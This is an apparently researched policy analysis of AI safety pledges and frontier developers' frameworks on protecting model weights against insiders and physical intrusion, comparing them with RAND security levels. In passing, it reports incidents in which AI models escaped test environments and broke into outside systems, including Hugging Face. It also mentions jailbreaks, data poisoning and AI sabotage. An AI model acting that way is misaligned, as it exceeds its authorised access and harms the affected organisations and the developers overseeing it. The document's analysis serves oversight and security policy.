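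These are allegations. On 6 November the engineer pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial will start on 20 January 2027 and that a conviction could bring up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, and ABC News reports that the company's statement also covered source code and customer data.

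OpenAI signed both the White House and the Seoul texts. Even if every allegation is true, the incident probably falls outside both, because the device recorded conversations and the commitments cover model weights. Executives might well discuss who can access the weights, or how, and a thief could use that information, but neither text covers that kind of leak. The Hiroshima heading, which refers to "physical security" across the AI lifecycle, could be read to include a conference room, but that reading is uncertain.

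If the clauses applied, OpenAI's defenders would have good evidence that its insider threat detection programme was "robust". Staff found the recorder about two days after the alleged planting, and OpenAI used its own models to trace it to one employee. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

Critics could also cite this case. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. The complaint alleges that the engineer had gone near the room several times without authorization and had repeatedly queried a workplace tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. The recorder was planted despite this activity. The complaint also mentions a second recorder, in a bag that the engineer allegedly left unattended in another room.

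The word "robust" is too vague to settle which of these accounts is right. If OpenAI had promised to find any unauthorised device in a restricted room within a week, it would clearly have kept that promise. RAND suggests monthly sweeps for devices at SL3, which is slower than what OpenAI seems to have managed here, though RAND was referring to the premises where weights are kept. Companies tend to treat specific wording as a risk, but a company that does its job well can also use such wording to prove it.

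The case also shows why it matters which attacker a promise refers to. Prosecutors pointed to the engineer's contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, alleged that the Saudi government had booked flights home for the engineer's family. Ifeng reports that the defence said the military officer who rebooked the flights for the engineer's wife and son was a relative by marriage. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "there is no spy story" at present.

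An employee with a government's help is a much more capable opponent than one acting alone, and might have custom equipment, expert advice and a safe country to go to. RAND puts a lone insider in its middle class of attackers and state operations in the top two. The pledges use the term "insider threat" for both, so a company that has prepared only for an employee acting alone has not broken them.

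### Government guidance that names measures

A text can be voluntary and still be specific. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) came out in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. No company has to follow it, but an organisation that does should, among other things:

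- limit access to the weights to a set of privileged users, under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone
- encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device made for that purpose
- store the weights in a vault or a separate, highly restricted zone
- switch off hardware connections it does not need, and guard against emanations, the stray signals through which equipment can leak data
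- be able to block a suspicious user immediately
- bring in outside experts to audit the system and try to break into it before it goes live

BadgeCo fails the first item because any of its 120 people, acting alone, can read the weights, while VaultCo passes. An official could use this list to distinguish the two companies in an afternoon.

The guidance does well on two of the six tests, asset and measure. It does less well on strength, because some of its advice applies only "as feasible" and "aggressively isolate" is no more exact than "robust". The outside audits would produce evidence, but organisations need not show it to anyone, and the guidance sets no deadlines. On the attacker, the agencies recommend that each organisation consider its own "threat profile" and get a threat model, a description of likely attacks, from whoever built the AI system. Two organisations could therefore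 follow the same list while preparing for quite different attackers. Most of the advice covers networks, logins and hardware, and little of it covers vetting staff or guarding buildings.

The agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built, not for the pledge signatories in their role as developers. The NSA (2024) announced it as help for defence contractors and owners of national security systems. A contractor running someone else's model therefore has official advice on guarding the weights that is more detailed than anything the model's developer accepted in the three pledges. Little in the list depends on who trained the model, so a developer could adopt most of it unchanged.

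### The case for loose wording

Perhaps the most obvious defence of the wording is that companies differ. The Seoul list includes both small start-ups and Amazon, and universities and charities can endorse the Hiroshima Code. A rule that two people must approve every access is a minor nuisance for a company with thousands of engineers but a serious burden for one with fifteen. Even the NSA guidance warns that not every measure will suit every organisation.

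This is a good argument against one list for every developer, but a weaker one against stating any level of security, because the danger from a theft depends on what the model can do and hardly at all on how many people the developer employs. A start-up's model that is as capable as Amazon's best is just as worth stealing, and if the start-up cannot afford to protect it, other people have good reason to want to know.

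Threats also change, so a list of measures from July 2023 would already look dated, and companies might keep following it after it had stopped working. Governments could have dealt with this by putting figures in the pledges and revising them every year. Existing documents already provide for revision. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, and they are supposed to publish any change in their approach to the numbered commitments, along with their reasons. The G7 promised to review its Code, and the NSA guidance has a version number on its cover.

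The worry that detail helps attackers has more force. A company should not publish the position of its cameras, the names of the people who hold its keys or the hours when the guards change. A minimum requirement reveals much less. Seven security agencies in five countries marked their guidance as free for anyone to share, and they presumably considered that attackers might read it. An attacker who learns that a company requires two people to approve each copy knows that bribing one of them will not be enough, and may give up.

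A promise can specify results without specifying methods. For example, a company could pledge: "By 31 December 2027, no single employee will be able to copy the weights of any model unless the company has published them, and an outside tester holding an administrator's credentials will try every year and report the result to the company's home government." That is 44 words, less than half the length of point 3. It specifies the attacker, the asset, the strength of protection, the date and the evidence. The company can choose its own methods, so the pledge allows for different firms and changing threats without revealing security details to a thief. It doesn't cover two employees working together or physical intruders, so a full pledge would need a few more sentences like it.

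The best argument for loose wording is probably that companies sign vague texts more readily than exact ones, and an imperfect promise from many developers might be a better start than a strict one from three. The White House described its commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio making a similar case for the Seoul text, which he considered an important step even though it would "obviously" need regulation alongside it. In the same article, Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, complains of "the vagueness of the principles" and calls the pledge a classic case of empty promises.

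Moles goes too far in criticizing the pledge as a whole, since the promise to publish safety frameworks had real content and a deadline. The complaint is fair when applied to insiders and physical security. Because the wording fits both BadgeCo and VaultCo, the twenty signatures show only that twenty companies say they spend something on insider security, which governments could already have safely assumed.

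## Which other pledges cover weight security, and which leave it out?

A British government paper from October 2023 is the only one of six other voluntary texts published since 2023 that mentions model weights, and no company signed it. A Canadian code and a Chinese industry pledge make general cybersecurity promises that could cover weights. The Paris summit statement, the New Delhi company commitments and the White House Accord of September 2026 deal mainly with other subjects.

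| Text | Date | Who made the promise | Closest it comes to weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's voluntary code | September 2023 | Organisations that choose to sign | An assessment of cybersecurity risk, with measures to match |
| UK "Emerging processes" paper | October 2023 | Nobody | A heading: "Security controls including securing model weights" |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Promises on the security of data and infrastructure |
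| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 governments | The word "secure" in a list of adjectives |
| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | AI companies | Nothing |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six US companies, with President Trump | Controls on what models do, checked by outside auditors |

### Weights by name, in a text nobody signed

The British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The paper describes nine groups of practices for frontier developers, one of them headed "Security controls including securing model weights". The heading omits the word "unreleased", which makes the White House and Seoul texts ambiguous, so it applies as clearly to models on sale as to those still in testing.

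The government let companies adopt as many or as few of the practices as they liked. But ministers had also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, responded under the paper's headings, which meant publicly describing how they protected their weights. The White House text had not required this, and the government's list seems to have led the companies to disclose more about weight security than that signed pledge had.

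Britain did not build on it. Seven months later it co-hosted the Seoul summit, where the pledge went back to "unreleased" weights.

### Cybersecurity promises that might stretch to weights

Canada launched its code on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), organisations are "encouraged to apply" its measures. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) groups the measures under six outcomes, such as accountability and transparency. Security comes under "validity and robustness", where signatories agree to assess cybersecurity risk and take proportionate measures, "including with regard to data poisoning".

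Data poisoning means adding corrupted material to a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. It is a real danger, but it differs from weight theft because a thief wants the model intact. A sensible company would count weight theft among its cybersecurity risks, but one that considered only poisoning would still have addressed the only risk named in the measure. The code doesn't mention insider threats or physical security.

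Canada's code probably leaves out weight security because Canada wrote it for organisations that manage AI systems as well as those that develop them, and a firm that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model usually has no weights to guard. Canadian officials are very unlikely to have overlooked the subject. The United States had consulted Canada about the White House commitments, made two months earlier, and about a month later Canada endorsed the Hiroshima Code, which refers to model weights and physical security. The National Law Review reports that six more organisations joined Canada's code in March 2025, when the government also published a guide for managers of AI systems.

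This explanation is only partial, though, because the code already assigns some measures to developers and others to managers, which is roughly the tailoring Wang and colleagues wanted from the White House text. Officials could have added a line on weights for developers alone. Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own models, signed both texts. It has promised the US government a programme to detect insider threats but has made no such promise under Canada's code.

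The Chinese commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. The 17 companies that signed in December 2024 included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, none of which is on the Seoul list. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models and to secure their data and the infrastructure their models run on. Securing that infrastructure helps protect the weights stored on it, but a company can harden its servers against outsiders and still leave dozens of its own engineers able to copy the weights.

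One reason for the omission may be that several of these companies publish the weights of many of their models, and published weights need no guarding. But Alibaba has kept some of its most capable models closed. Even a company that plans to publish a model has to guard its weights until tests show that publication is safe, because after a leak it could no longer choose to withhold them.

### Paris and New Delhi

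About 60 governments signed a statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 that took note of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but added nothing to them on weight security. The summit was a natural place to say more about security, because it was also the Seoul signatories' deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. The statement instead covers matters such as access to AI, jobs and energy use. It uses "secure" as one of several adjectives for the kind of AI the governments want, along with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

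The United States and Britain, which had done the most to get weight security into the earlier texts, declined to sign the statement. One of Britain's objections was that the statement did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which do not cover security. There are two commitments, one on data about how people use AI and the other on testing models in more languages.

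The omissions from the Paris and New Delhi texts are weak evidence, however, that anyone had stopped caring about weight theft. Both summits had a different agenda, and their texts leave out most other safety topics as well. A pledge about testing models in Hindi and Swahili wouldn't obviously include a clause on server security. The White House Accord is harder to explain this way, because its whole subject is the controls that frontier developers should have.

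### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

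The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
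2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Neither webindia123 nor Mascellino mentions anything in the Accord about weight theft, insiders or physical security. The Accord's first layer lists "cybersecurity" alongside biological and chemical threats as an area in which a company monitors its own model, so the word refers to harm the model might do to others. In the 2023 White House text, it meant the company's defences against intruders.

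The first layer does seem to cover one kind of theft. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be accessing technical systems in a way its developer never intended. Mascellino connects the wording to several similar recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that got beyond their test environments. Some defences against a model copying its own weights would also hinder a human thief, such as a hardware cap on the data leaving a server, which RAND recommends at SL4. But most measures that stop a dishonest engineer, such as background checks and a second person's approval for each copy, do nothing to stop a misbehaving model, and a company could satisfy the first layer without them.

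The companies have agreed to four layers of checks on a model but not to preventing theft of its weights. This gap matters to the Accord's own aims because all four layers operate inside the company and would not reach a stolen copy running elsewhere.

The timing was also unlucky. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord on 29 September. By the dates reported in the case described earlier, the recording device was already behind the television in OpenAI's conference room, and staff found it the next day. Even if the signatories had met two weeks later, they might not have added a sentence on insiders, because the Accord's wording seems to follow the summer's incidents, which were about models rather than employees.

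None of this cancels the companies' earlier promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in 2023, and xAI signed the Seoul commitments, so each of the six has promised to invest in insider-threat safeguards for its weights. Amazon and Microsoft, which also signed in 2023 and rent out servers on which other companies run models, are not among the six.

### Auditors without a brief on weights

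The Accord is nevertheless a better piece of machinery than the White House commitments, the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments, none of which came with a deadline for security measures or an inspector. The Accord has an outside auditor, a committee to read the auditor's findings and, since December, a timetable. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports a January date for board reviews too. (Stan lists SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.)

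The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is slightly odd. Until the end of January, an auditor can only check whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company.

Suppose BadgeCo, the invented company whose 120 engineers can all read the weights, joined the Accord. Its auditor would check how BadgeCo monitors its model for dangerous abilities and whether anyone responds to the alarms, but would have no reason to ask who can copy the weights. If the auditor did ask, BadgeCo could show that a security engineer checks the access logs once a month, as intended, and the board would receive a clean report. Weight security would therefore have to be on the auditor's list, and someone would have to write down how good the protection must be. The January standards are the first opportunity to set that requirement.

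Nothing in the Accord prevents that. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying of the Accord, "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do."

A planned technical roadmap on cybersecurity is the other place where weights could be covered, depending on which kind of cybersecurity it addresses. A roadmap for limiting what models can do to other people's networks would closely fit the first layer of the Accord, and one for using AI to find and repair weaknesses in public systems would fit the administration's other work on AI, but neither would have to mention weights. Only a roadmap for securing AI developers would clearly cover them, and even that could focus on hackers and leave out insider threats and physical security, as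 a lot of cybersecurity guidance does.

The people in charge may make this more likely. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's office oversees agencies that spend much of their time on foreign spies, so he is probably more inclined than other officials to ask how a company would notice an engineer recruited by one.

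### Did weights lose priority, or move elsewhere?

The texts that name model weights all date from the ten months between July 2023 and May 2024. The four pledges and statements that followed, from the Chinese commitments to the Accord, do not single out weights. Governments and companies may have lost interest, or they may have moved weight security from general pledges into company policies and law, where it can be specified more exactly.

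The argument that interest in weight security has faded rests mostly on the Accord. The US government wrote the original clause on weights, and five of the six companies had signed it. The companies could hardly have objected to repeating a promise they had already made, yet nobody seems to have thought it worth adding a sentence on theft to the two-page document, where it would have fitted easily. Trump also did not want a long list of duties. Mascellino reports that he has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise takes the Accord to mean that the United States will stay with self-regulation.

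But the same administration had addressed theft in a separate document three months earlier, when Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. The order's stated policy, as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, includes protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". That plausibly covers model weights, which the 2023 White House text had already classed as intellectual property. Another law firm finds some continuity between the order and the Biden-era commitments, even though the order pointedly contrasts the two administrations. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) highlights model security in its title.

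Other evidence also suggests continued interest in weight security. Four more organisations joined the Seoul pledge in February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Seoul signatories have written security measures into their own safety frameworks, and several governments have since put weight security into codes and laws. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology were still refining their security levels in 2026.

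The second explanation is therefore the better one, at least for the large American developers. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because a statement of policy in an executive order places no duty on a company, and Jones Walker's account suggests that the difficult part was getting industry to accept obligations. In the firm's view, the drafters left unresolved the disagreement that nearly stopped the order, and got past it by weakening the provision that asked the most of companies. The order also brings a new risk, because government access to a model before release could, depending on how it works, add government staff and premises to the people and places a developer has to consider when securing its weights. Skadden advises companies to consider allowing for up to 30 days of such access.

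The move also makes companies harder to compare. The old clause was vague, but it was the same for OpenAI in San Francisco and Zhipu in Beijing. When the details are left to company policies, each firm picks its own terms and can change them without consulting the others. When they are left to law, the protection depends on where a company does business and whether its government legislates. Canada presented its 2023 code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The code, with its one line on data poisoning, was still open for signatures two months later.

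## What security levels have the Seoul signatories set for themselves?

Each of the 20 Seoul signatories promised a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on severe risks. By December 2025, 12 had published one, and 11 of the 12 frameworks covered the security of model weights. Only Google DeepMind matched its models to levels on the RAND scale. The other companies wrote their own levels or had none, and a label such as "level 3" or "critical" can mean quite different things at different companies.

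### What the Seoul text left to each company

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and plans how to stay within them. In paragraph IV, each company promises, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep within those thresholds.

Each company decides for itself which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them, what protection they require and which thieves that protection should stop. AGORA's copy of the text also lets companies choose what a threshold measures, such as a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the safeguards already in place. The main limits are that someone should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies should take account of best practice and international standards as these emerge.

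The largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had policies when the Seoul commitments were announced. Google DeepMind had published its first four days earlier, on 17 May 2024. The organisers were asking the other companies to do what these three already did, but the three had made different choices in their policies.

### Who has published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks clause by clause. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. It is therefore hardly neutral about their value, but it quotes the clauses at length.

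The December 2025 edition lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai), although the deadline was the Paris summit ten months earlier.

Naver's framework is the only one in which METR found nothing on weight security. This may not break the Seoul promise, which mentions controls on weights only as an example. Cohere and Nvidia cover weights but set no capability thresholds, so their protection does not clearly increase as their models become more dangerous. Nvidia's clause, for instance, "initially" restricts access to essential personnel when a model shows frontier capabilities.

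METR also found that nine companies had conditions for halting deployment of a model they cannot make safe, and eight had conditions for halting development. Halting development matters more for weight security, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it has been trained, even if its launch is delayed. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such conditions, although all four had accepted paragraph IV.

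### Nine companies compared

The table uses the latest versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy on severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The other rows use the clauses METR quoted in December 2025, and "none quoted" means those clauses do not address the point.

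| Company | Trigger for stronger security | Attacker named | Insiders | Physical security | Link to RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking (2025 standard) | Employees, except sophisticated or state-compromised ones (2025 standard) | Sweeps for intruders and listening devices (non-binding 2024 plans) | SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
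| Google DeepMind | Five capability thresholds | At Level 2+, well-resourced non-state groups | Insider risk teams and background checks, as examples | Better data-centre security, as an example at Level 4 | Levels 2+, 3 and 4 |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Left to OpenAI's threat modelling | Several people approve access to weights | Mentioned in the governance framework | Cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2 instead |
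| Microsoft | "High" or "Critical" risk | At High, most cybercrime groups | Named as a threat at High | At Critical, probably tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth | None quoted |
| Amazon | Model crosses a "Critical Capability Threshold" | "A malicious actor" | Permission groups and hardware security tokens | None quoted | None quoted |
| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk | Hackers, without further detail | Access for a core team at High and a few experts at Critical | None quoted | None quoted |
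| xAI | None quoted | "A motivated non-state actor" | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| G42 | Capability thresholds | From Level 2, criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups | None quoted | None quoted | Its own four levels |
| Naver | No clause on weights | None | None | None | None |

Microsoft makes the clearest promise about insiders. At its High level, security should stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's description of SL3. For Critical models, Microsoft says it will likely need physical limits on the bandwidth between machines holding weights and the outside world, similar to the hardware cap RAND recommends at SL4. It adds that the technology needs more work.

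Meta's top level, Critical, is in one respect weaker than High, the level below it. At High, Meta limits access to a core research team and adds protections against hacking. At Critical, fewer people have access, but the protections apply only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta also promises to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce a critical risk, and that promise may matter more than the qualification.

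Amazon gives more technical detail than most signatories, including the type of encryption it uses, but does not specify how capable an attacker its measures should stop. xAI considers its security already good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" but does not list its measures against theft. That phrase could describe a teenager, a ten-person criminal group or one of xAI's own engineers, and stopping them would require different RAND security levels.

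### How Google DeepMind gets from a danger to a level

Google DeepMind's framework comes closer than any other signatory's to using RAND's scale as a graded standard. Its second version, from February 2025, added recommended security levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

The company first tests whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", an ability that could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, so it has time to prepare before a model reaches it. It then looks up the security level it recommends for that ability.

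| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage |
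| Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | A thief could build stronger models, but much of the speed comes from systems around the model |
| Do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost | 4 | A thief could soon have far more powerful models |

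Google introduced the "2+" in April 2026. Before then, it recommended plain Level 2 for the first three abilities. Google had promised the White House an insider threat programme in 2023, yet nearly three years later it still recommended Level 2, which RAND did not design to stop insiders, for a model that could help with a biological attack. Google may well have been doing more in practice, and it says its security often exceeds these minimums.

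Google DeepMind now adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Its examples are teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks for people with sensitive access and round-the-clock security staff. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, calls the change especially valuable now that companies increasingly recognise the insider threat.

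The new level is still hard to place on RAND's scale. Level 2+ looks like SL3 in the attackers it addresses, insiders and well-resourced criminals, but its measures are weaker. Google DeepMind mentions preventing "unilateral access", where one person can reach the weights alone, only at Level 3. BadgeCo, the invented company from earlier, could plausibly reach 2+ by hiring an insider risk team, running background checks and improving its testing, even if each of its 120 engineers could still read the weights without anyone else's approval.

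The reasoning about biological weapons also has a gap. Google DeepMind bases the security level on who would gain most from the model, and judges that these people are unlikely to be capable thieves. But the thief and the user may be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could post them online, and anyone with enough computing power could then use them. The company recognises that a leak of such weights "could be highly damaging".

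Google DeepMind is more candid in its reasoning about cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but still recommends a security level aimed at non-state attackers because it thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much.

Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the measures RAND lists under them. Using the label "Level 3" therefore doesn't commit the company to, for example, RAND's suggested limit on how many people can copy the weights. The company can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If several companies justified their security by comparison with each other, the least careful could set the level for all of them.

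### Anthropic's ASL-3 and the insiders it leaves out

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. ASL-3 consists of safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

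The security half sets a required result rather than a list of controls. Under the May 2025 version, which METR quotes, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To show this, it had to map the likely attacks, align its defences with industry security frameworks, plan for audits and independent testing, and document how it would protect models on a partner's servers. The last requirement covers rented data centres, which the G7's reference to "physical security" left open.

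The previous October, Anthropic had described the measures it was planning. Anthropic (2026) still publishes these plans alongside the policy's version history and calls them non-binding. Under the plans, nobody would have permanent access to the weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, confirm with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. Anthropic would also plant fake weights to catch intruders, sweep its premises for surveillance devices and intruders, and hire people to test its physical security. This is more than the other companies in the table offer on hidden devices, and it comes close to what RAND suggests at SL3.

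On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard by changing a footnote. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both very skilled and under a government's influence. The new wording excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. The standard still covers a contractor who copies a file on the last day of the job. It does not cover a senior engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, or an equally skilled engineer who acts alone, although SL3 is meant to stop the engineer who acts alone.

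Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. Its main worry about biological and chemical weapons at this level was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. It added that so few employees could steal the weights that insider theft hardly changed the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI than about theft.

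The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, because a jailbreak can spread online in hours, while someone who steals weights for a government will probably keep them secret. The point about the small number of capable employees is weaker, because one of them could publish the weights and give everybody access. The timing also looks bad. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", but made it in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. To its credit, Anthropic published and explained the change, as the Seoul commitments require. Few outsiders would have noticed it without the changelog.

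Anthropic made the larger revision in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

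Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. For new weapons, however, its own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development, and would use the logs to look for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

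The industry recommendations are much stricter about insiders than ASL-3. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. If other companies adopted this, it would be a far stronger promise than anything in the White House, G7 or Seoul texts, but Anthropic does not commit to doing it alone.

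Later revisions in 2026 were smaller. The July version, 3.4, lets Anthropic share its unredacted risk reports with a group of at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, partly because the company is growing. This is a small safeguard against insiders, though it protects information about risks rather than the weights.

### OpenAI reaches a level it had not defined

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. For High models, it requires six kinds of security practice, including threat modelling, access management and auditing. For Critical models, it planned additional safeguards during development but did not specify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, noted this omission soon after the framework's second version came out. According to the text METR quotes, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became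 Critical.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and added "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", among other measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

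OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new controls, which include isolating risky work from the internet, reducing standing privileges and continuously testing the defences against simulated attacks. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the controls aim to stop a model from escaping, but some would also slow down a thief. OpenAI did not say which kinds of thief Astra's weights should now be safe from.

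On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI clearly took the problem seriously, since it also paused some training for two weeks and accepted what it called great cost and delays. But outsiders could judge how well it was guarding its first model at its highest level only from the phrase about weight protections and encryption, which would fit SL2 or SL4 equally well.

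The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a little more specific. It includes encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people for access to weights. OpenAI also aligns its security programme with ISO 27001 and uses SOC 2 assessments, in which outside auditors examine a company's controls. Both are useful, but neither corresponds to a RAND level. The entry on weights is titled "Protection of unreleased model weights", which repeats the ambiguity over "unreleased" in the White House text from three years earlier.

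### The same label, different protection

Three of the 12 companies refer to RAND. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, Anthropic recommends one of them to the industry, and Magic takes measures from RAND's recommendations without choosing a level. Magic also promises to make theft extremely hard for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. Because only Google DeepMind has adopted the scale, customers can't use it to compare Google DeepMind's security with another company's.

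The level numbers are misleading because they don't share a common scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers outside attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3 but leaves out the most dangerous employees. G42's Level 3 is meant to resist determined attempts with state support, which RAND would put at SL4 or higher. Even G42's Level 2 should make theft by a state-sponsored group "highly unlikely", which is far more than RAND expects of SL2. In OpenAI's governance framework, "Tier 3" rates how dangerous a model is and doesn't directly measure how well OpenAI guards it.

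G42's scale also doesn't define Level 4 as more secure than Level 3. Both definitions describe the same attacker in nearly the same words, and only Level 3's mentions algorithmic secrets as well as weights. G42 presumably means Level 4 to be harder to defeat, since it calls that level "maximum safeguards".

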